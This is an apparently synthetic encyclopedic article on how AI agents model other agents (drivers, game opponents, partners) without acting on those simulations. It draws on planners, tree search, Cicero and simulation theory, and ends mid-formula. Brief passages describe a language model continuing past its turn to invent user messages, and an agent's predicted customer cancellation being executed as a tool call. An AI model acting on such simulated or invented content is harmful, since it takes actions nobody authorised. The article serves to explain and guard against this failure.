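# Separating an AI agent's simulation of other agents from its own action selection

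## What does it mean to simulate another agent without acting on the simulation?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions to pursue some aim. Most agents operate around other agents, including people. A self-driving car shares the road with other drivers, a poker program plays against opponents, and a travel-booking chatbot deals with customers who change their minds. These agents do better if they can predict what the others will do. Researchers call predicting another agent's beliefs, aims or actions *agent modelling*. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, defines a model as a function that takes some part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal, or the broad class of behaviour it belongs to. Albrecht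 and Stone consider informing the modelling agent's own decisions the most important use of such a model.

An agent can predict another driver's decision by simulating it. The agent takes what the other driver can see and seems to want, and computes what a driver in that position would choose. This simulated decision has the same form as the agent's own decisions ("go", "wait"), and sometimes the same machinery produces both. The problem is how to use the simulated decision as evidence about the other driver without carrying it out.

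### A car at a junction

A self-driving car has stopped at a junction while another driver approaches on the crossing road. The car can go or wait. Its *beliefs* are the probabilities it assigns to things it cannot observe directly, such as whether the other driver has noticed it. Its *world model* computes the results of each possible action, such as where both vehicles would be two seconds later. *Utility* is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the car's own aims. A *policy* is a rule that takes a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each action. The other driver also has a policy, which the car tries to reproduce in its simulation. *Action selection* is the process that determines what the car does next.

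Suppose going is worth 2 to the car if the other driver yields and −10 if not, and waiting is worth −1 either way. The simulation gives a probability of 0.7 that the other driver goes. The expected value of going is therefore 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−10) = −6.4, which is below −1, so the car waits. It should go only if the probability that the other driver goes is below 0.25.

Suppose the car still correctly forecasts a 0.7 probability that the other driver will go, but 30% of the time a fault makes it enact the decision it simulated for that driver, whatever its own planner chose. The simulated decision is "go" 70% of the time, so the car goes 21% of the time. Its expected payoff falls from −1 to 0.21 × (−6.4) + 0.79 × (−1), or about −2.13.

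This calculation treats the simulated decision as a random draw, unrelated to what the real driver does on that occasion. The fault does more harm when the simulation is more accurate. Suppose the simulation always predicts the other driver's choice correctly. A car without the fault then goes when the other yields and waits when the other goes, for an average of −0.1. The faulty car does the same on 70% of occasions, but on the other 30% it copies the other driver, so it enters the junction exactly when the other car does. Copying averages −7.3, which brings the faulty car's overall average to −2.26. The fault now lowers the average by 2.16 per junction, compared with 1.13 when the simulated decision was random.

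Using the figure of 0.7 also assumes that the other driver will do the same thing whatever the car does. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) poses the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" If the other driver would yield 80% of the time on seeing the car pull out, going would be worth −0.4, and waiting would be the mistake. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) connects forecasts that ignore the car's own plan with the "frozen robot" problem, in which a machine holds back because it assumes that nobody will react to it. The car's candidate action is therefore a proper input to the simulation, but the simulation's influence on the car's choice needs watching.

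### A criterion for leakage

Leakage is influence between a simulation and the agent's own choice by any route other than the prediction that the simulation exists to supply. The working criterion for it is this reference's own and not a standard definition in the field. Hold fixed the prediction, the situation and the agent's aims; the internal details of the simulation should then make no further difference to the action. In symbols, let *a* be the action, *q* the prediction, *s* the situation, *u* the agent's aims, and *z* everything else that goes on inside the simulation. An agent without leakage satisfies

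P(*a* | *q*, *s*, *u*, *z*) = P(*a* | *q*, *s*, *u*).

The faulty car fails because its action depends on the simulated draw. Its prediction is 0.7 at every junction, but it goes with probability 0.3 when the draw is "go" and never goes when the draw is "wait".

The criterion is too strict as it stands, because it also rules out deliberate imitation. A car entering an unmarked, half-flooded car park might sensibly decide to do whatever a local driver would do there. Its path would then match the simulated driver's in details that a forecast of "left" or "right" leaves out, such as how wide to swing round a drain. But the car's own action selection chose to imitate the driver because doing so served the car's aims. One way to tell this from leakage is to change the stakes. If the penalty for a collision at the junction rose from −10 to −100, a car that had been imitating on purpose would stop.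 The faulty car still goes 21% of the time, and its average falls to about −15.4.

Simulations also take time. A car that takes an extra second to simulate a driver who is hard to predict may miss a gap in traffic. The simulation's running time, rather than its prediction, has then changed the car's action. The criterion counts this as leakage, though for most purposes it is a scheduling problem.

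Influence can run in either direction. In outward leakage, the simulated agent's decision, aims or state passes into the simulating agent's own conduct. The fault above is the plainest case, but aims can leak too. To simulate a driver in a hurry, the planner might set the penalty for waiting to 8 and then fail to restore its own value before scoring its own options. Waiting then scores −8 and going −6.4, so the car pulls out every time. This happens without the planner copying the other driver's decision, because it is scoring its own options with the other driver's penalty for waiting.

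In inward leakage, the simulating agent's own beliefs, aims or skills distort its simulation of the other agent. Suppose the car's own policy is cautious and would yield 80% of the time in the other driver's place. If that caution carries over into the simulation, the car predicts that the other driver will go with probability 0.2. Going then appears to be worth −0.4 to the car, and it enters a junction where going is really worth −6.4. The car's knowledge can distort the simulation in the same way. Its sensors may pick up a cyclist whom the other driver cannot see, and a careless simulation will still show that driver braking for the cyclist.

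The criterion cannot detect inward leakage, because it holds the prediction fixed and inward leakage distorts the prediction. A second criterion is needed. If the candidate action that the forecast assumes and the evidence about the other agent are both held fixed, the simulated decision should not change with the modeller's own aims or with facts that only the modeller knows. A log of forecasts and actions would help to separate the two faults, since outward leakage produces actions that make no sense given the forecast, while inward leakage produces wrong forecasts and actions that are reasonable given those forecasts.

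### Prediction and planning in driving software

Some driving software computes a decision for every nearby vehicle. In the method of *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), each simulated vehicle observes the traffic around it at each step, selects an action with a learned behaviour model, and moves according to a model of vehicle motion. Other planners extend each vehicle's current speed and heading into the future. This is still agent modelling, but it involves no simulated decision that could leak into the planner's own action selection.

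INTERACT, a driving planner built by Distelzweig and colleagues, separates predicting what vehicles will do from choosing what its own car does. Its predictor divides each vehicle's path into half-second pieces and generates the next piece for every vehicle in the scene, including the planner's own car. The planner replaces each prediction for its own car with the corresponding piece of the plan under consideration, and reads out only the other vehicles' movements. A separate optimiser then refines and scores the plan against that forecast, so the predictions for the planner's own car never reach the steering.

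Letting the forecast depend on the plan helped only where other drivers had reason to react. In lane-change scenarios, forecasts that ignored the plan lowered the score by 4.36 points, from 89.07 to 84.71. On a broader set of difficult scenes, they scored 0.14 points higher than forecasts that depended on it.

Many systems use one network to both predict and plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories for the company's own vehicle. A separate onboard validation layer checks those trajectories before the car follows them. Such a check can stop a dangerous plan whatever produced it, but it doesn't show whether a simulated decision influenced the plan.

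Using one network for both prediction and planning can make both worse. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small robot-navigation model separately on the two tasks and compared which weights changed most. Weights in the top 10% for both tasks made up 8.35% of all the weights in either group. For the top half, the figure was 39.25%. Two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 5% and 33%, so much of the rise comes from selecting more weights. The stronger evidence is that when they merged the two sets of changes into one model, performance on each task levelled off well below what it reached alone. This shows that the tasks compete for capacity, but not that the robot acts out what it predicts pedestrians will do.

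Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a driving model's prediction of other vehicles affects its own plan, as it should. They trained simple classifiers to read vehicles' future positions from the internal activity of three driving models, then altered that activity so that it encoded a different future for one nearby vehicle. The decoded plan for the model's own car changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model that copies recorded drivers, 37 of 58 for one that learned by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a traffic-prediction model. Predictions about other vehicles therefore seem to influence these plans, though not in every case.

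Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles from the scene at random. With no other traffic, the policies left the road more often and made worse progress, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The researchers suspect a spurious dependence on other vehicles. They may be right, but it would be hasty to call this dependence leakage, because removing a vehicle changes the driving situation as well as any simulation of the vehicle's driver, and the training data contained few empty roads.

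### Tokens, roles and harnesses

A language model also predicts sequences piece by piece. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps.

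Nothing in this procedure is an agent yet. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a predictive model, which has learned to forecast the sequences in a dataset, from an agent, which acts in a world. A predictive model can be turned into an agent by carrying out whatever action it predicts a capable agent would take. A model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess this way. Here the predicted move becomes the action, whereas the INTERACT planner discarded its predictor's guess about the car's own next move and no other output.

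The chat format indicates whose words come next. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model, like any other language model, only continues a sequence of tokens. Each message in a chat has content and a role, which is the party the text belongs to, such as user, assistant or tool. A program turns the list of messages into one long sequence, with special control tokens at the boundaries.

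OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models is a typical example. Each message consists of a start marker, a header that gives the role, another marker, the text, and an end marker. The five roles, in order of priority when instructions conflict, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Assistant messages also have a label that separates the model's working notes from its answer to the user. The model produces one special token when it finishes its answer and another when it calls a tool, and either token signals the surrounding software to stop generating.

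If the software failed to stop there, the model could continue past its finished answer, and a plausible continuation is the user's reply. Hugging Face also warns that some models may continue the user's message if the tokens that open the assistant's message are missing. Models can invent user messages because all that separates the two parties is a few tokens, the model's training to produce them in the right places, and a program that acts on them.

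That program is part of the harness, the ordinary software around a language model that assembles its input and carries out its actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

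*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user, which ends the turn.

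A role label indicates how the model should treat a passage and is only loosely tied to who wrote it, even when everything works. For example, before a person's first request, Codex inserts a message in the user role that states the current folder and the command shell.

Leakage has practical consequences because the harness acts on what appears in the assistant's role. For example, a sales agent might correctly predict that a customer is about to cancel an order. That prediction should inform what the agent offers next. But if the agent outputs the predicted cancellation as a tool call, the harness cancels the order.

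## How do planning algorithms keep simulated choices apart from real ones?

A chess program computes millions of possible replies for its opponent, but it never plays any of them as its own move. A game in which each side moves once is enough to show why.

### A two-move tree

The program plays L or R, and the opponent then picks one of two replies. Each outcome has two payoffs, the program's first and the opponent's second.

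| Program's move | Possible outcomes | Outcome the opponent prefers | Value of the move to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | (6, 1) or (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| R | (2, 2) or (5, 0) | (2, 2) | 2 |

The program works backwards from the outcomes. If it plays L, the opponent prefers a payoff of 2 to 1, which leaves the program with 0. If it plays R, the opponent prefers 2 to 0, which leaves the program with 2. The program therefore plays R. It has made three choices, two of them on the opponent's behalf, but it plays only the one at the root of the tree, which represents the current position on the board.

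If a bug makes the program use its own payoffs at the opponent's positions, L looks worth 6 and R worth 5, so the program plays L. The real opponent then takes the outcome that pays it 2, and the program gets 0. This is inward leakage, because the program's aims have replaced the opponent's in the simulation. The reverse bug, using the opponent's payoffs at the root, is outward leakage. Both moves lead to a payoff of 2 for the opponent, so the program would have no reason to prefer R, which is worth 2 to it, over L, which is worth 0.

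Classic minimax search assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, that choice is also best for the opponent. The program can therefore store one number per outcome, taking the maximum at its own positions and the minimum at the opponent's. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states the guarantee that made this approach so successful, which is that a minimax strategy in a balanced game of this kind does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

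Outside zero-sum games, the assumption can lose the agent a lot of payoff. Minimax also plays R in the tree above. But if the opponent's payoff in the first outcome after L rose from 1 to 3, the opponent would choose that outcome. L would then be worth 6 to the agent, but minimax would still play R and get 2.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Most games have far too many positions to search to the end. Monte Carlo tree search samples them instead. Each simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree, choosing at every position the action with the highest value of

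*Q* + *C* √(ln *N* / *n*).

Here *Q* is the action's average payoff so far for the player whose turn it is, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the action, and *C* is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions. When the walk reaches a new position, the search adds it to the tree and estimates its value, often by playing random moves to the end of the game. It then updates the averages along the path.

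In the two-move tree, random replies would give L an average of 3 and R an average of 3.5. As visits accumulate, the simulated opponent favours the replies that are better for it, and the averages fall towards 0 for L and 2 for R. When time runs out, the program plays the root action with the best results. In a longer game, the program also simulates many of its own later moves, but it doesn't commit to them. After the opponent's real reply, it searches again from the new position.

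Recent systems have language models write the simulator for this kind of search. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules and records of five sample games, and had it write the game as a Python program. Tree search then chose the moves, running 1,000 simulations for each. Each program labels every position with the player to act and gives every player a separate reward. The interface in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same division, with one function that returns whose turn it is, another for each player's payoff, and a third for what each player can see.

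The third function matters in games with hidden information. A poker program that lets its simulated opponent respond to the program's own cards will predict the wrong bets, which is another case of inward leakage.

Lehrach and colleagues' agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar comparison in Connect Four, which the search won 29–1. These scores reflect deeper look-ahead and fewer illegal moves, so they are weak evidence about leakage. But separation written in code can be tested, which matters more here. Lehrach and colleagues checked the generated rules and rewards against recorded games and sent failures back to the language model for repair. Even after 500 calls to the model, the gin rummy code failed more than a fifth of the checks on new games. A mistake in the payoff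 function could bring back the error in the two-move tree even if the search kept the players apart correctly.

### Planning with beliefs about other agents

The searches described so far require the opponent's payoffs as input, but an agent usually has to infer them, along with what the other agent believes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) starts from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the state of the world directly and revises its beliefs about it after every action and observation.

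An *interactive* POMDP adds uncertainty about other agents. The planner assigns a probability to each combination of a physical state and a model of the other agent. Some models are simple, such as one in which every action is equally likely. An intentional model includes the other agent's beliefs, payoffs and senses. The planner solves it as a separate planning problem to find that agent's best action.

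Let *s* be the physical state, *m* the model of the other agent, *a* the planner's last action, *c* the other agent's last action and *o* what the planner then observed. Primes mark values after the two actions. The updated belief is

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) · P(*c* | *m*) · P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *c*) · P(*o* | *s*′, *a*, *c*) · P(*m*′ | *m*, *s*′, *a*, *c*),

where the sum runs over every earlier state, model and action of the other agent. The first factor is the old belief. The second is the prediction from the solved model, and the third is the effect of both actions on the world. The fourth measures how well the result fits the planner's observation. The last tracks how the other agent's own beliefs would have changed, given what it probably observed.

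The simulated decision enters the update only as the probability P(*c* | *m*). To choose its next action, the planner averages over the other agent's possible actions and picks the action with the best average payoff for itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe this as using decision theory descriptively to predict others and prescriptively to choose for oneself.

The example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. A listening player hears the growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. When either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next turn. If one player opens a door while the other listens, the listener hears the creak from the correct side 90% of the time. With these scores, a player that looks only one step ahead opens a door when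 it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

Suppose the planner models its rival as a player of this kind that ignores the planner. One growl makes the rival 85% sure of the tiger's location, and two matching growls make it 97% sure, so the planner expects it to listen twice and then, with probability 0.745, open a door. The planner listens three times and hears a growl from the left each time, with a creak from the right alongside the third growl. If it ignored the rival, it would be 99.5% sure that the tiger was on the left and would open the right-hand door. The full update makes it only about 85% sure, because the rival has probably just opened that door and moved the tiger, which makes the first two growls worthless as evidence. The rival's simulated decision to open the right-hand door is therefore a reason for the planner to leave that door shut and listen again.

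The rival might also be modelling the planner, including the planner's model of the rival, and this nesting could continue without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on.

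If each level contains up to *M* models, planning at level *l* requires solving on the order of *M*ˡ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Planning over an unlimited number of steps is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Practical versions therefore approximate the solution. For example, *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses random sampling.

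Because of the cut-off, the planner can also misjudge an opponent that reasons more deeply than the planner's models allow. Adding levels cannot fully solve this, because a perfectly optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of it. This circularity arises directly when agents simulate each other's programs.

### Prediction and choice in Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so labelling whose turn it is no longer establishes who acts on what information. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues consider Monte Carlo tree search unsound for such games. Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that Meta researchers presented in December 2022, first predicts what the other players will do, then chooses its own orders in a separate step.

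As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the predictions start from a network that imitates human players. Imitation alone is brittle, so the planner assumes that each player *i* chooses a policy π*ᵢ* to maximise

*uᵢ*(π) − λ · KL(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*).

The first term is the player's expected payoff. The second penalizes departures from τ*ᵢ*, the imitation network's policy, using KL, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger λ makes the predictions more human-like and less driven by payoff alone. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that, with λ at 0.1, this kind of search predicted human Diplomacy moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better.

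Cicero predicts each rival's move separately, using only the board and the messages it has exchanged with that rival. This helps keep Cicero's private knowledge out of the prediction. For example, if Cicero is planning a joint attack with an ally, the victim doesn't know about the plan, so the prediction of the victim's move must not depend on it.

Each prediction also produces a policy for Cicero itself, because what a rival does depends on what it expects Cicero to do. Cicero does not play that policy. It samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves, reweights them to allow for coordination in conversations it cannot see, and picks the action *a* with the highest value of

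*u*(*a*, predicted moves of the others) + λ log τ(*a*).

Here *u* is Cicero's own expected payoff, and the second term favours orders that fit what Cicero has told other players. With λ set to 0.003, the second term has little weight. If the imitation network assigns one order a hundredth of the probability of another, the less likely order needs only about 0.014 more expected payoff to be chosen. Cicero used larger values of λ to predict its rivals' orders, so it could expect them to play like people while departing from human play in its own orders.

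Cicero's orders come only from this final choice, but a language model writes its messages, based on the actions planned for Cicero and the recipient. Some of these messages contradicted the plan, and a filter caught 65% of the contradictory ones in a small test set. The planner's separation of simulated choices from real ones was therefore more reliable for Cicero's orders than for its messages.

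Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its human opponents averaged 12.4%. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole plays well, but the league games did not test how much separating prediction from choice contributed.

### Partners unlike the planner

A planner can keep its own moves separate from its partner's and still play badly because the partner it simulates behaves differently from the real one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for a shared reward.

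One of their agents computed the best joint plan for both cooks but carried out only the first step of its own part, never the moves it had simulated for its partner. It then replanned after seeing what the partner actually did. It worked very well with a copy of itself, but its score fell sharply when its partner was a network that imitated people. The researchers noticed that the planner modeled its partner as moving optimally, whereas people play much more slowly. Giving the planner an exact model of its partner raised the score considerably. An approximate model could make performance worse, because the agents got stuck in loops.

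The same pattern appeared in agents that learned by trial and error. Some trained with copies of themselves (self-play) or with a population of similar agents. Others trained with a network that imitated human players. In tests with 60 people, the agents trained with the human-imitating network scored higher in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually expected everyone to walk in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

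Competition hides the error of overestimating a person's skill, because the person's mistakes benefit the program. In a small zero-sum example from Carroll and colleagues, the program plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In their example with shared payoffs, the program plans for 8 and gets 1, even though its model of the person's goal is correct.

However, much of the learned agents' trouble in the original game came from unfamiliar positions rather than from false expectations about partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately and then paired them. In one kitchen, agents scored 163 with the partner they had trained with and 59 with strangers. When the researchers started training episodes from a wider range of positions, still without training different agents together, the scores became 184 and 140.

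In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only with itself, but in an enormous variety of kitchens. It worked better with people than agents trained with a varied population of partners in one kitchen did. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that wider experience might recover much of the lost performance. This leaves the planner as the best evidence for their original explanation, since it can plan from any position and still did poorly with a partner unlike itself.

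Training with varied partners still seems to help. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a game where two players must meet at the same goal. When both the partners and the goal locations were new, an agent trained only on varied locations scored about half as much as one also trained with varied partners. In *Overcooked*, an agent trained on both kinds of variety also had the highest average score when paired with 73 people.

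### What the guarantee depends on

Tree search labels each simulated choice with the player making it and uses that player's payoffs to determine the choice. When information is hidden, the planner also needs a separate record of what each player can see. These features keep the planner's own aims and knowledge out of its predictions of other players. The planner acts only on the choice at the root of the tree, so it doesn't carry out the moves it simulates for its opponent. These safeguards don't make the predictions accurate, as the *Overcooked* planner showed.

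A trained network can perform well without any of these features. Zhang and colleagues' agent condenses the game so far into one internal summary. One part of the network uses this summary to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires some expectation about the partner, and another part uses it to choose the agent's action. Training the network to predict improved its scores, and a simple classifier could identify the partner's skill level from the summary. But the part that chooses actions receives the whole summary rather than the finished prediction. Leakage is therefore possible, and the scores cannot show whether it occurs.

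*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating opponent modelling from action selection. Its agent models opponents with dedicated networks that the training signal for its own choices cannot alter, which protects the opponent model from one source of distortion. However, one of those networks learns to predict the agent's own future rewards, and during play the agent acts on a blend of the networks' internal summaries, so the boundary is still much looser than in a search tree.

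Training does not generally favor a stricter separation, because it rewards good results however the network obtains them. In *Overcooked*, both cooks receive the same reward, so a network that used one set of payoffs for itself and its partner would score no worse. The same network would fail in the two-move tree, where the opponent's payoffs differ from its own. Some game-playing networks also learn to look ahead internally. Any labels for the players in these networks are patterns of activity that researchers have to find by experiment.

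## What happens when an agent models others with its own decision machinery?

A search tree needs a payoff function for each player and a record of what each player can see. An agent that lacks these can instead run its own decision process on the other agent's supposed beliefs and aims, and treat the resulting decision as a forecast. We call this *shared-machinery modelling*. In the 1980s, philosophers proposed that people understand one another this way, and much of the debate that followed also applies to machines.

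### Simulation theory

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced simulation theory in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman was an early and influential defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of predicting a chess opponent's next move. The player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, feeds them into their own decision-making mechanism, and attributes the resulting decision to the opponent.

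Normally this mechanism leads to action. Frank stands outside a café, wants a beer and believes that the café sells beer, so he decides to go in and does. Someone who only imagines being Frank can run the same mechanism on an imagined desire and an imagined belief. It produces an imagined decision to enter the café, and the person stays put. Simulation theorists describe the mechanism as running *off-line*: its inputs are pretended, and its output becomes a prediction instead of an act. (In people, this also depends on the brain suppressing movement.)

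The output of a simulation needs careful handling even when it is a belief rather than an action. *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and colleagues, 1996) gives an example in which Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and that Maria, whom he has just met, is Italian. Someone predicting Sven's next thought can run their own reasoning on these two beliefs and conclude "Maria likes pasta". If the predictor stored that conclusion directly in memory, they would come to believe it themselves, so they have to store it as "Sven thinks that Maria likes pasta".

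The theory's founders disagreed about how simulation works and what it covers. In Goldman's version, a person runs the simulation, recognises the resulting mental state by introspection, and then attributes it to the other person. Gordon thought introspection was unnecessary. In his version, the simulator imagines *being* the other person, so that "I" temporarily refers to that person, and finds out what they believe by considering how the world looks from their position. Gordon's version seems to leave the least room for labelling the thoughts as someone else's while the simulation runs. Heal limited simulation to rational thought. In her view, we can use it to predict that someone who wants sushi will phone a sushi restaurant, but not how a drug will affect that person's mood.

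Heal also pointed out that simulation doesn't require reuse, because a mind could contain a second decision mechanism that follows the same principles and handles only imagined inputs. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft replied that a second mechanism would be wasteful, and that imagined beliefs mix with real ones. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and really believes that people in France speak French, will conclude within the scenario that people in Rome speak French. A simulator therefore needs most of its own beliefs and has to exclude the ones that the other person lacks.

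### The rival theory and the lottery tickets

According to the main rival view, called theory-theory, people predict one another using largely unconscious knowledge about minds. For example, they know that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two views to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics or build a model and test it. In simulation theory, a person's own mind serves as the model.

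Daniel Dennett argued that simulating someone is a way of applying a theory about them. Someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind has to use knowledge of physics, so someone who imagines being another person must use knowledge of psychology. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble one another in a way that they don't resemble bridges. When two systems are similar enough, running one shows what the other will do, even if neither contains a theory of how it works. But the prediction is then only as good as the resemblance, which is why the *Overcooked* planner in Carroll and colleagues' study played badly with slower partners.

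Stich and Nichols looked for an experiment that could show whether people predict others' behavior by simulating them or by using a theory of how people think. If people simulate, their predictions should go wrong only when their decision mechanism differs from the other person's or when they give it the wrong inputs. Predictions based on a theory can also go wrong because the theory has gaps. A systematic mistake that neither wrong inputs nor a different mechanism could explain would therefore count against simulation.

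They thought they had found one in an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Langer sold $1 tickets for a football pool in an insurance office, letting some people choose their ticket and handing others one. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students, who predicted no significant difference. Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris objected that the students had heard about both conditions at once and had a minute or two to think between purchase and sale, while Langer's subjects had days, so the students had probably simulated the wrong situation.

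Nichols and colleagues accepted this and designed a better test. They gave 30 people a ticket for a $30 lottery, letting half of them choose their ticket from three. After a five-minute grammar exercise, they asked each person for a selling price. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $6.29 on average, compared with $1.60 for the rest. Another 77 people each watched a video of one condition and predicted the price. Their average prediction was $7.82 with a choice and $9.37 without. After the researchers dropped every prediction above $15, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47. Neither difference was statistically significant. The observers had seen exactly what happened and came from the same population as the sellers, so Nichols and colleagues concluded that they were using a theory that did not include this effect.

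The effect then came into doubt when four experiments failed to reproduce it under the same conditions. Nichols, Stich and Leslie replied that their own sellers had shown the effect and their observers had still missed it. That is true, but each group had only 15 sellers, so chance may have produced part of what the observers missed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) add that people who choose a ticket may be reluctant to part with it even if they don't think it is more likely to win. Someone watching a video may not feel that reluctance, in which case the simulation had the wrong inputs after all.

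Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, applied the argument from error more broadly. Young children, for instance, tend to assume that someone who doesn't know something will get it wrong, although an ignorant person can guess correctly. A crude theory of minds would easily explain this mistake, but defenders of simulation reply that children's limited processing capacity can explain it too. Most researchers now think that people both simulate and theorise, but nobody has established how much of each they do. The designer of an artificial agent can often decide how much it relies on each method, so the risks of each matter.

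### Tuning oneself and holding a twin belief

An agent can reuse its own decision machinery in two ways when it simulates another agent. In *empathic modelling*, it adjusts itself until it would behave as the other agent does. The self-driving car at the junction did this when it simulated a driver in a hurry by raising its own penalty for waiting. In *gemini modelling*, a term from agent foundations (the theoretical study of how idealised agents reason and decide), the agent models a belief by holding another instance of the same belief. If the driver believes that the crossing road is clear, the car holds "the crossing road is clear" in a form that can combine with other beliefs and lead to decisions, as the belief does in the driver.

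This differs from how the car models a rock. The car may store the rock's weight as a number, but the number doesn't weigh anything. A twin of a belief has the same implications as the original, conflicts with the same evidence and supports the same actions. The two kinds of modelling usually occur together in people, though an actor can play someone pompous without adopting any of that person's particular beliefs.

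The distinction suggests that a belief held in working form should be harder to isolate than a description of that belief. This is an inference from how the two forms work, not an experimental result. Suppose that the person predicting Sven is also cooking dinner for Maria, and follows the rule "if a guest likes pasta, cook pasta". The belief "Maria likes pasta" triggers the rule, while the description "Sven thinks that Maria likes pasta" doesn't. During the simulation, the cook holds the belief in the form that triggers the rule, and avoids acting on it only if some label or barrier marks it as Sven's.

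The cook can't solve this by disconnecting the belief from everything else, because the prediction depends on those connections. Without them, the cook would need a separate rule for each conclusion Sven might draw, which is how theory-theory says people predict each other. Descriptions are therefore easier to contain but require much more knowledge about how other minds work. The same reasoning applies to aims. Unlike the raised penalty, a note that another driver hates waiting doesn't affect how the car scores its own options.

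### One network for both players

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) presents a neural network that models another player with its own decision machinery. Two players move around a grid and can see everything except each other's goal. Their rewards depend on both goals, so each player benefits from working out what the other wants. The method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), finds the goal that would have led the agent itself to act as the other player did.

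The network *f* has a single set of weights, θ. It takes the state of the grid from one player's position, that player's goal and the opposite player's goal, and returns a probability for each action. (It also estimates future reward, which helps with training.) Let *s* be the grid from the agent's own position and *s*′ the grid from the other player's. Let *g* be the agent's goal and *h* its current estimate of the other's goal. The agent uses the network in two ways:

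acting: *f*(*s*, *g*, *h*; θ)

modelling: *f*(*s*′, *h*, *g*; θ).

The estimate *h* is a list of numbers, one per possible goal, which are all equal at the start of a game. When the other player takes an action *a*, the agent runs the network in modelling mode and reads off the probability of *a*. It then calculates the error

*L* = −log P(*a* | *s*′, *h*, *g*; θ),

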